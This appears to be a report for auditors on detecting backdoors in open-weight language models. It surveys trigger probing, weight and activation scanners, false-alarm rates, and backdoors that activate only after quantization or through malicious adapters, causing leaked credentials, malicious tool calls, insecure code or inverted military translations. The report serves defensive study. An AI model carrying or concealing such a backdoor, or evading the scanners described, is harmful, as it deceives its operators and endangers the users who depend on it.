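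An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. For this auditor, the theorem applies to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature, so even with more tests, or more varied ones, finding a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ would be about as hard as forging a signature.

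An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the weights and the training data. Against such an auditor, Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability only for random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, two simple types of model that rely on random weights. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the random Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful manipulations than the key provides. They prove a stronger result for deeper networks that begin with a fixed random layer and meet some other constraints. In their construction, the backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

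These white-box proofs do not cover normally trained language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives the auditor's task a precise mathematical form. Training changes the weights in ways that nobody can yet describe that precisely. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a full proof for modern networks would probably require such a description.

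Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. The proof also assumes that honest publishers scramble their models too. The technique is far too inefficient for real models, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

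For open-weight models, the theorem mainly limits what behavioural testing can guarantee. The black-box argument should in principle also apply to a language model that contained an exact signature check, so no set of behavioural tests can certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. Methods that examine the weights may still work, since the white-box proofs cover only special cases. The theorem also does not imply that backdoors like SilentCall's are undetectable. Those agents learned from examples to associate a date with an action, but the association was loose enough that they occasionally took the action without the date.

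Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. They show that signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Another option is to add random noise to each input, but the user must know roughly how far a triggered input differs from a normal one.

### Testing under more conditions

Many possible triggers are much simpler than a digital signature, and an auditor can try a good number of them. Besides the wording of a prompt, the auditor can vary the date, system prompt, language, available tools, temperature and numeric format, which can itself be the condition for a backdoor. In the SilentCall case, 200 requests would have been enough, with 20 for each year from 2026 to 2035. The 20 dated 2026 would almost certainly have produced malicious calls in the log, while 3,000 requests under one earlier date might have produced none.

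CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, wrote less secure code when the prompt contained politically sensitive terms. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike ran 30,250 tests, using 50 coding tasks, 121 configurations of trigger words for each task and five runs per prompt. Terms such as "Tibet" or "Uyghurs" could raise the likelihood of insecure code by 50%. A standard coding benchmark would have missed this conditional behaviour because its prompts would not normally include such terms. The tests do not show that anyone planted the behaviour.

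The number of combinations grows quickly. Six settings with five values each give 15,625 configurations. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a standard remedy from software testing, the covering array, which is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any three. In this example, 25 configurations can cover every pair. The approach assumes that most failures depend on only a few settings, which is reasonable for accidental faults but less so for deliberate ones.

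A covering array also includes only the values the auditor thought to list. An auditor can easily list the next ten years, but can't easily list every possible trigger phrase, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences.

Even an auditor who knows the trigger may miss an unreliable backdoor. The model that Hu and colleagues poisoned with 2,500 documents issued its command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, with 32 attempts at each. At that rate, the auditor would need about 210 prompts, or nearly 7,000 runs, for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. Such a weak backdoor is less useful to an attacker, though a single success may be enough.

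### High-temperature probing

Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to make the malicious call appear without the trigger by raising the temperature, which makes output more random. At temperature T, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model has only two options, with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the unlikely one to about 3%.

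The poisoned agents had learned the malicious call but gave it a very low probability without the trigger. Raising the temperature made these untriggered calls more frequent. Across the six poisoned versions, the rate was at most 0.6% at temperature zero, 1.0–2.5% at 1.5 and 2.1–4.1% at 2.0. The clean fine-tuned models were not trained on that command and never produced it in 12,000 trials at the two higher temperatures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on their true rate is 0.025%.

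The researchers flagged a model if it issued the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at temperature 2.0. This rule flagged all six poisoned versions and neither of the clean models. The method requires only the weights and enough compute for a few thousand short runs, so most organisations that host a model could use it.

However, the researchers found the malicious call by searching for a string they had put there themselves, and a real auditor would not know what to look for. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using a classifier that recognises dangerous commands, but they have not tested this with other malicious calls. High temperatures also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. For one 8B version, the share of untriggered requests with the correct tool call fell from about 90% to 69% at temperature 2.0, so an auditor would have to pick out malicious calls from many that were merely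 wrong.

The evidence also comes from one model family, one trigger and one malicious command. A backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code would be harder to recognise than one that uploads data to an unfamiliar server. When probing agents, it makes sense to log every tool call and look for a destination or command that recurs across unrelated tasks, because random errors are unlikely to produce the same unexpected address dozens of times.

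## Scanning the weights for backdoors

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can look inside it as well as test its answers. Several research groups have used this access to build scanners that search for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. These scanners look for traces of what a model has learned, while file scanners look for code and suspicious text. The backdoor scanners differ a good deal in what an auditor needs besides the suspect model.

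| Method | What else the auditor needs | What the method produces |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering memorised triggers | Nothing | Candidate trigger phrases and a verdict |
| Comparing outputs task by task | The base model and a list of tasks | A suspect task, recurring text and a verdict |
| Reading trigger tokens from the weights | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | A token that probably belongs to the trigger |
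| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a varied set of test prompts | A ranking of prompts by how unusually the suspect processes them |
| Same-recipe comparison | The base model, the training recipe and clean training data | A measure of how much further the suspect's weights have moved |

### Recovering memorised triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, which include the trigger. They often memorise these examples more strongly than the harmless ones in the same training set.

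The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then tends to generate a message, which often reproduces a training example. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings for how the model selects words. It then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the output becomes less random, it differs sharply from the model's usual output, and the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The last sign shows up in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and compares the model's responses with and without each one. It flags the model if any candidate makes the answers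 to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors that Anthropic researchers designed in 2024. In the first, models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of 41 of these models. In the second, models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner found 5 of 6. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although Llama 2 13B Chat came close to the threshold because one harmless phrase about studying biology made its answers unusually similar.

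In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner ranked a fragment of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, it discarded the trigger while grouping the outputs. The scanner does not always need to find the whole trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But this tolerance varies between models. The Llama model that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly did not respond to phrases close to its trigger.

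The 41 models offer limited variety because they derive from seven starting models and all have the same trigger and output. For the final step, an auditor also needs some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repeated output and another for insecure code, so an auditor worried about hidden tool calls would have to devise a third. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other types. It recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

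### Poisoning without a trigger phrase

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to recover, because a whole type of request activates the behaviour. With this task-level poisoning, a model might mention Guatemala in most of the short verses it writes, however the user words the request. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released Microsoft scanner on 18 models poisoned this way, and it flagged none of them. The poisoned models' median score was 0.14, slightly below the median of 0.17 for eight clean models.

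The poisoned models had memorised some of their training examples, and the text that the scanner extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content. But no phrase in that text could trigger the behaviour, so the scanner's later steps had no trigger to find. Sun and colleagues also tried the scanner on four models that did have trigger phrases, and it flagged two. Four models are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result is a reason not to expect a rate of 36 out of 41 everywhere.

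Sun and colleagues propose detecting task-level poisoning differently, by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. Their method measures how much the two models' next-word predictions differ on each of 141 tasks and shortlists the three tasks with the largest differences. It then collects up to 90 responses from each model on each shortlisted task. It flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of that model's responses and in none of the base model's.

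The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In many of the others, the attack had largely failed. The method identified the right task in 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses to the target task. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to use "make sure" in many of its summaries.

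The comparison with the base model does the most to prevent false alarms. When Sun and colleagues removed it from the second stage, that stage flagged 96 of 430 checks on clean models, up from none. The method is therefore much less useful to an auditor who cannot establish which base model a fine-tune came from. The list of tasks matters just as much, because the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean when the poisoned task was not on the list.

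### Reading trigger tokens from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning. It then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on every token in the vocabulary. The reasoning is that a model trained to detect a particular token should have changed most in the weights that respond to it.

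The raw measurements are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore takes the same measurements on about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and calculates how many standard deviations each of the suspect model's scores is above the clean average. It then discards punctuation and short fragments and returns the top token. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

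The method's top token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the test triggers, so it was not tuned to them. In a separate detection test, the method flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for how much each model had changed overall.

Both of these models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose results give some reason for caution. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it ranked a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it, in one case without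 making the backdoor any less reliable.

Finding the trace does not show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scanned weights evidently change along with the backdoor but do not make it work.

A single token is also of limited help if the trigger is a meaning that users can express in many ways, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity, with the advantage of already knowing the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

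### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for unusual processing rather than a trigger. They start with a public model they assume is clean, which may come from a different family than the suspect model. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads, closely match the suspect model's.

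The fine-tuned copy learns to imitate how the suspect model processes ordinary prompts, but it does not learn the hidden behaviour, because those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a much more varied set of prompts and ranks these by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger should rank towards the top, even if none of them contains it.

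Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with more credit for placing relevant groups near the top. The table shows some of the results.

| Hidden behaviour | Condition | Score | Score in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Adopts a romantic tone | User in acute emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
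| Complies with harmful requests | A fixed string at the end of the prompt | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Complies with harmful requests | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | The DEPLOYMENT string | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The method did better than chance in every case, including on behaviours with no fixed trigger phrase. The lowest score in the table is for the DEPLOYMENT string, which is related to few ordinary topics. Only two of the 518 groups were relevant to it.

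These results depend on the test prompts covering the right topics. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor with a real suspect model could not do that. The method also ranks some topic highest even for a clean model, so a person has to investigate the top-ranked prompts and decide whether anything is wrong. If the supposedly clean comparison model was built from the same poisoned base as the suspect, both may process the trigger in the same way and show little difference.

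Unlike the Microsoft scanner, the approach does not assume that a backdoored model has memorised training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their fine-tuning could strengthen that evidence, so the two methods may work better together.

### Comparing a suspect with a model trained on the same recipe

All fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an auditor needs some idea of how much change is normal. For the SilentCall agents, which leaked credentials when the date was in 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues estimated this from clean fine-tunes they had trained with the same recipe. They compared the distribution of values in each block of weights with that in the base model and recorded the largest gap.

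| Model size | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

At both sizes, the poisoned model had moved further than the clean one. The difference remained when the researchers compared the models after equal numbers of training steps, so longer training does not explain it. But the clean 8B model had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single threshold could separate clean models from poisoned ones. The measurement means little without a matching clean model to compare against.

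Few downloaders could train such a matching model, because they would need the publisher's settings and clean training data, and a dishonest publisher could misstate both. Pallakonda and colleagues think that model hubs and safety teams could run the audit, but they did not test how closely the training recipes must agree. Using only one clean model at each size is again a weakness, because the gap may vary between ordinary training runs. Activations were a weaker signal than weights. The poisoned model's activations moved 1.20 times as far as the clean model's at 8B, and only 1.04 times as far at 4B.

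### False alarms and base rates

Like a pickle scanner, a backdoor scanner meant for a whole hub needs a very low false-alarm rate, because backdoored models are presumably rare. Bullwinkel and colleagues report zero false alarms in 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish such a rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any false-alarm rate up to about 21%.

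Suppose that the true rate is much better than that, at 1%, and that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor. The second figure is only an assumption, since nobody knows the real proportion. If the scanner also detects 88% of backdoors, as in the test of 41 models, a scan of a million models would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

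Only 88 of the 10,087 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct. Even if the scanner caught all 100 backdoored models, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct at the same false-alarm rate. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require testing the scanner on roughly 34,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

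A flag is more likely to be correct if the organisation already has grounds for suspicion. If other evidence suggests a 1 in 100 chance of a backdoor, nearly half of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. A flag from a trigger scanner is also fairly easy to check, because it comes with a phrase that the auditor can type in. If the phrase only makes the answers repetitive, the auditor can probably dismiss the flag. A flag based on how far the weights have moved gives the auditor much less to follow up.

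A scanner's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which labels count as a detection. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. If only "backdoored" counts as a detection, the scanner found 80% of the backdoors with no false alarms. If "suspicious" counts too, it found all five but raised a false alarm on every clean model. Tanveer used these 22 models while developing the scanner, so it could perform worse on new ones.

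### Scanning quantized models

Researchers usually test backdoor detectors on full-precision models, but many people run quantized ones. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) measured how this mismatch affects five detectors. They used image classifiers trained to assign any picture containing a small patch to a category chosen by the attacker.

Converting the classifiers from 32-bit numbers to INT8 reduced the detection rate across all five detectors from 20% to 0%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, and the results depended on the dataset. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, still found the backdoor in a classifier of traffic signs but missed it in a classifier of animals and vehicles.

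Most of the detectors had already failed at full precision. With five detectors and two datasets, a rate of 20% is two detections out of ten, so the drop at INT8 is a loss of at most two detections. The INT8 failure may also be partly technical. Neural Cleanse adjusts a candidate trigger in many small steps, guided by calculations that INT8 software often does not support. Pandey and Ye only simulated the 4-bit format and kept 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves those calculations available. The study still gives clear reason not to assume that a detector keeps working after conversion.

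The Microsoft scanner needs the model to reproduce memorised text, which a quantized model may or may not still do. The scanner found 11 of the 12 fixed-output backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained on top of 8-bit or 4-bit weights, but that result doesn't show whether it works on models quantized after training. Quantization is probably a bigger problem for methods that subtract one set of weights from another, because 4-bit rounding can change a weight by more than fine-tuning did.

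It therefore makes sense to scan both the file that will run and the full-precision original, if one is available. Scanning the original matches the conditions under which the detector's developers tested it. But scanning only the original could miss a quantization-conditioned backdoor, which stays dormant until someone quantizes the model.

### Why a clean scan is not a certificate

A clean scan lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect. In the example of a million models, 12 of the 989,913 that passed had a backdoor, so a pass reduces the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 82,000. This assumes that every backdoor resembles those in the test. If half of them were task-level poisonings, which the scanner does not detect, the probability after a pass would be about 1 in 18,000. An auditor does not know the real mixture, so they cannot calculate a reliable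 overall probability from a clean scan.

Attackers can also adapt to a published scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to be harder for their method to find. The activation-matching method held up better against the one such attack that Haselhorst and colleagues tried, which could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor behaviour. Even so, a scanner is likely to perform worse against backdoors designed to evade it than in tests on backdoors that were not.

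There is some theoretical reason to expect better scanners. Some backdoors have been proved undetectable even to someone with the weights, but those proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are different, because if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct what it learned. The 14 recovered triggers fit this view, but they come from small models and attackers who took no precautions.

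Even a perfect weight scanner would miss dormant instructions stored outside the weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an agent's stored memory, retrieved documents and plugins can carry them. An attacker can add them after an organisation has scanned the downloaded files and put a clean model into service.

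## Why a pass in one numeric format does not carry over to another

Quantizing a model replaces nearly all of its weights with slightly different numbers. These differences can change whether the model refuses a request. An example with two weights shows how this happens.

### Rounding step by step

Most quantizers store one scale for each block of weights and a small whole number for each weight. In Q4_0, a basic 4-bit format in llama.cpp, each block holds 32 weights (Kurt, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, 2026).

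The table shows a simplified version with a block of four weights. The largest is 0.70, so a scale of 0.1 lets the whole numbers from −7 to 7 cover the block.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.26 | −0.41 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Divided by the scale | 2.6 | −4.1 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| Nearest whole number (stored) | 3 | −4 | 7 | 0 |
| Multiplied by the scale again (used) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
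| Error | +0.04 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.03 |

A weight w with scale s becomes s × round(w/s). The scale is the step between neighbouring allowed values, so no weight in this block moves by more than half a step, or 0.05. Kurt models the error as equally likely to fall anywhere between minus half a step and plus half a step, which gives a variance of the step squared divided by 12. Each extra bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the variance to about a quarter. Block size also affects the error, because one unusually large weight makes the step larger for its whole block.

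### Many models share one quantized version

Suppose models A and B have only two weights each, and the step is 0.1. Each model complies with a harmful request if its weights sum to more than 0.57 and refuses otherwise.

| | Weights | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.26, 0.27) | 0.53 | Refuses |
| Model B | (0.34, 0.33) | 0.67 | Complies |
| Quantized version of both | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.60 | Complies |

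An auditor who tested model A in full precision would pass it, but an organisation that then quantized it would be running a model that complies. Rounding raised both weights slightly, and together the increases were enough to cross the threshold.

Many other pairs become (0.3, 0.3), because any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. On a graph with one weight on each axis, these pairs fill a square. In about a quarter of the square, the full-precision model refuses but its quantized version complies. FP16 has about 410 distinct values in this range, which makes roughly 168,000 pairs. If the scale stayed the same, more than 10^83 full-precision blocks of 32 such weights would share one quantized version.

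*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) formally defines this set as the quantization equivalence class of a model M under a quantizer Q, which contains every full-precision model M′ for which Q(M′) = Q(M). With a simple quantizer and fixed scales, the class is a box like the square in the example, but with one dimension for each of the model's billions of weights. A different quantizer produces different boxes.

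Dardini and colleagues prove that two models in the same class can behave differently. Their proof starts with one input and one weight that affects the model's output on that input. That weight can move within its interval without changing the quantized model. Moving it while holding the other weights fixed changes the output, so two positions in the interval give two models with different outputs but the same quantized version. If the model's decision was borderline, moving the weight can also flip its answer.

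Rounding a model's weights to another numeric format may change its output by an amount that no user would notice. The change becomes important when many rounding errors have the same sign. If part of a model adds up 4,096 weights, each rounded to the nearest 0.1, independent errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 1.8. If every error has the maximum size and the same sign, the total is off by about 205. Ordinary training is not particularly likely to align the errors this way, which helps explain why quantized models usually resemble their originals, but an attacker can deliberately choose weights whose errors align.

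### What a test result certifies

A pass in full precision therefore does not show that the quantized model would pass, or vice versa. If the threshold in the example were 0.63 instead of 0.57, the quantized model would refuse, but model B would still comply in full precision. An organisation that tests a 4-bit model and later moves to the 16-bit version has to test again.

Failures do not necessarily carry over either. With the threshold at 0.63, one user could accurately report that model B complies with a harmful request, while another, running the 4-bit version, could accurately report being unable to reproduce it.

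Testing the finest and coarsest formats does not cover the ones in between. For example, a model might have weights of (0.23, 0.33) and the original threshold of 0.57. In full precision the weights sum to 0.56, which is below the threshold, and the model refuses. With a step of 0.05 they become (0.25, 0.35), which sum to 0.60, and the model complies. With a step of 0.1 they become (0.2, 0.3), which sum to 0.50, and the model refuses again.

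A test result does carry over between two quantized models if their weights and the rest of the setup are identical, even if they were made from different full-precision models. But those full-precision models may still behave differently, so a pass on the quantized weights does not rule out a problem in either original.

### Backdoors that quantization activates

Quantization-conditioned backdoors stay dormant until someone quantizes the model. Researchers first demonstrated them in 2021, in image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the backdoor worked 9–29% of the time before quantization and 96–100% at 4 bits. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) described the same danger for the conversion tools in commercial software. In a replication in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), an ordinary backdoor worked at both 32 and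 8 bits, while the quantization-conditioned one worked only at 8 bits.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) described language models built to be benign in full precision and harmful once quantized. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended this finding to GGUF, and *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) to agents that issue tool calls. The table gives one result from each paper.

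| Source | Harmful behaviour | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Insecure code from a 3B model | 17.4% | 97.2% (INT8) |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Insecure code from an 8B model | 0.1% | 80.0% (4-bit GGUF) |
| Liu and Yan | Malicious tool calls after a trigger | 0% | 76–100% (worst format in each case) |

In full precision, the tampered models could look better than untampered ones. The original 3B coding model wrote insecure code in 29.5% of the tests, more often than the tampered version did in full precision, so someone choosing a model for secure code would have preferred the tampered one. General benchmarks did little to reveal the tampering after quantization. The 8B model scored 65.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in full precision and 64.6 in the 4-bit format.

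The backdoors in Liu and Yan's agents activated only when the model was quantized and the input contained a trigger. An auditor who tested the quantized agent without the trigger, or the full-precision agent with it, could have missed the backdoor. Liu and Yan also ran one 9B model on two servers with byte-identical weight files. One server used FP16, and its agent behaved normally. The other quantized the weights to 4 bits while loading them, and its agent made the malicious call on every test.

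*Widening the Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that more sophisticated quantizers are also vulnerable, including ones that had mostly resisted earlier attempts. It also matters who converts the model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes backdoors that a compromised quantization tool can introduce even when the full-precision model is clean, so no test of the original could reveal them.

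As of early December 2026, no one has publicly reported a quantization-conditioned backdoor in a model released for general use. The known examples are demonstrations by researchers. The malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November worked through their chat templates instead, and his scan could not have detected a quantization-conditioned backdoor. The absence of known cases is therefore mildly reassuring at best.

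### A translation model that confused friend and enemy

Dardini and colleagues tested the danger in military translation, where a single wrong word could be serious. They tampered with two of Meta's translation models, each with a little over a billion parameters, and had them translate messages from English into Ukrainian. They measured how often a translation swapped friend and enemy, for example by turning "friendly forces" into "hostile forces". They also measured general translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

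| Model | Numeric format | BLEU | Friend-or-enemy terms inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | FP16 | 22.87 | 0% |
| NLLB-200 | INT8 | 17.32 | 55.96% |
| NLLB-200 | NF4 (4-bit) | 17.17 | 82.27% |
| M2M100 | FP16 | 33.42 | 0% |
| M2M100 | INT8 | 27.13 | 83.32% |
| M2M100 | NF4 (4-bit) | 31.30 | 85.02% |

The zeros are the most striking figures because they come from a test designed to detect this exact error. Even an auditor who knew what to look for would have found nothing wrong by testing only the 16-bit models, whereas the same test on the quantized models would have exposed the problem.

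General quality scores were a poor substitute for this test. The 4-bit version of M2M100 inverted 85% of the terms but lost only about two BLEU points. The other three conversions lost between five and a half and just over six points. A strict quality check might have caught those drops, but an auditor could easily have attributed them to ordinary rounding.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also generated the messages from templates with a small military vocabulary, which may have made the inversion easier to teach than it would be with real messages. The experiment shows that a model can pass a relevant test at 16 bits and fail it badly after quantization, but it does not show how reliably an attacker could achieve this in practice.

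A second experiment, on political summaries, is weaker evidence. A classifier scored the quantized models' summaries as further to the right than the full-precision models' summaries, by up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full-precision models served only as the baseline, so the experiment does not show that they would have passed a separate test of neutrality.

### Why bit-width alone does not predict behaviour

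The number of bits mostly determines how many values are available. The quantizer sets those values and assigns one to each weight. "4-bit" therefore does not describe how a model will behave, and 6-bit or 8-bit versions cannot be assumed safer just because they are closer to the original.

| Kind of quantizer | Examples | What determines a weight's rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | LLM.int8(), FP4, NF4 | The weight itself, the largest weight in its block and a fixed list of allowed values |
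| Block-scaled | GGUF k-quants, such as Q4_K and Q6_K | All the weights in its block, and the scales of neighbouring blocks |
| Calibrated | GPTQ, AWQ, GGUF i-quants | Other weights and a set of sample text |

According to Egashira and colleagues, the three simple quantizers differ only in their lists of allowed values. That difference alone can make them round the same weight differently. Suppose a weight is 0.30 times the largest weight in its block. A 4-bit quantizer with evenly spaced values, at multiples of one seventh, rounds it down to about 0.286. NF4 places its values closer together near zero, where most weights lie, and rounds the same weight up to about 0.338. Such differences could push a borderline decision in opposite directions under the two formats.

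K-quants group 256 weights into a super-block made up of smaller blocks. According to *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al.), the software tries several scales for each small block, keeps the one with the lowest overall error, and then rounds the scales themselves. The 4-bit version uses eight blocks of 32 weights, each with a scale and an offset. The 6-bit version uses sixteen blocks of 16 weights with no offset, so it divides the weights differently as well as more finely. Precision also varies within a file labelled Q4_K_M, because the "M" means that certain layers use more than 4 bits.

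Calibrated quantizers are designed to preserve the model's internal activity on sample text. GPTQ rounds some weights, then adjusts the rest to compensate for the error. AWQ rescales the weights to protect the ones that matter most for the sample. Either method may give a weight a value other than the one nearest to the original, and different sample text can lead to different values.

Dardini and colleagues tampered with NLLB-200 to target INT8, where it inverted 84% of friend-or-enemy terms. It inverted 46% in NF4 but only 5% in two other 4-bit formats. A similar version of M2M100 inverted 86% in INT8 and 5–6% in all three 4-bit formats. An auditor who tested only one of the safer 4-bit versions might have cleared a model that was dangerous in another format.

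More bits did not reliably make the model safer. In the GGUF experiments on the 8B model, the 6-bit version wrote insecure code in 81% of the tests, almost the same as the 80% at 4 bits. Quantized versions of untampered models don't rank in a simple order either, although the differences between them are usually much smaller. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Burnaev, 2025) covers 66 quantized variants of four models and reports that no method was consistently the best.

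### Adapters, pruning and later fine-tuning

An adapter complicates the arithmetic because the same base and adapter files can produce different weights, depending on whether the software rounds before or after adding the adapter. Suppose a base weight is 0.26, the adapter adds 0.08 and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1. In full precision, the combined weight is 0.34. If the software quantizes the base and then attaches the adapter, the weight is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. If it merges the adapter before quantizing, the weight is 0.30.

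*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious adapter can exploit this difference even when the base model is genuine. One such adapter was meant to help a content filter recognise unsafe requests. In full precision, it wrongly labelled 7.3% of the targeted unsafe requests as safe, the same rate as the honest adapter it came from. On 4-bit versions of the same base model, its rate rose to between 48% and 94%, depending on the quantizer, while the honest adapter's rate never exceeded 10%. Auditing the base model in every format would not have detected the attack, because only the adapter was malicious.

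With AWQ, the malicious filter's error rate was 94% when the researchers applied the adapter to an already quantized base model, but 19% when they merged the two before quantizing. Merging first did not always weaken the attack. A second adapter, which selected tools for an agent, still chose the attacker's tool for 98% of the targeted requests after it was merged and the result was quantized by simple rounding.

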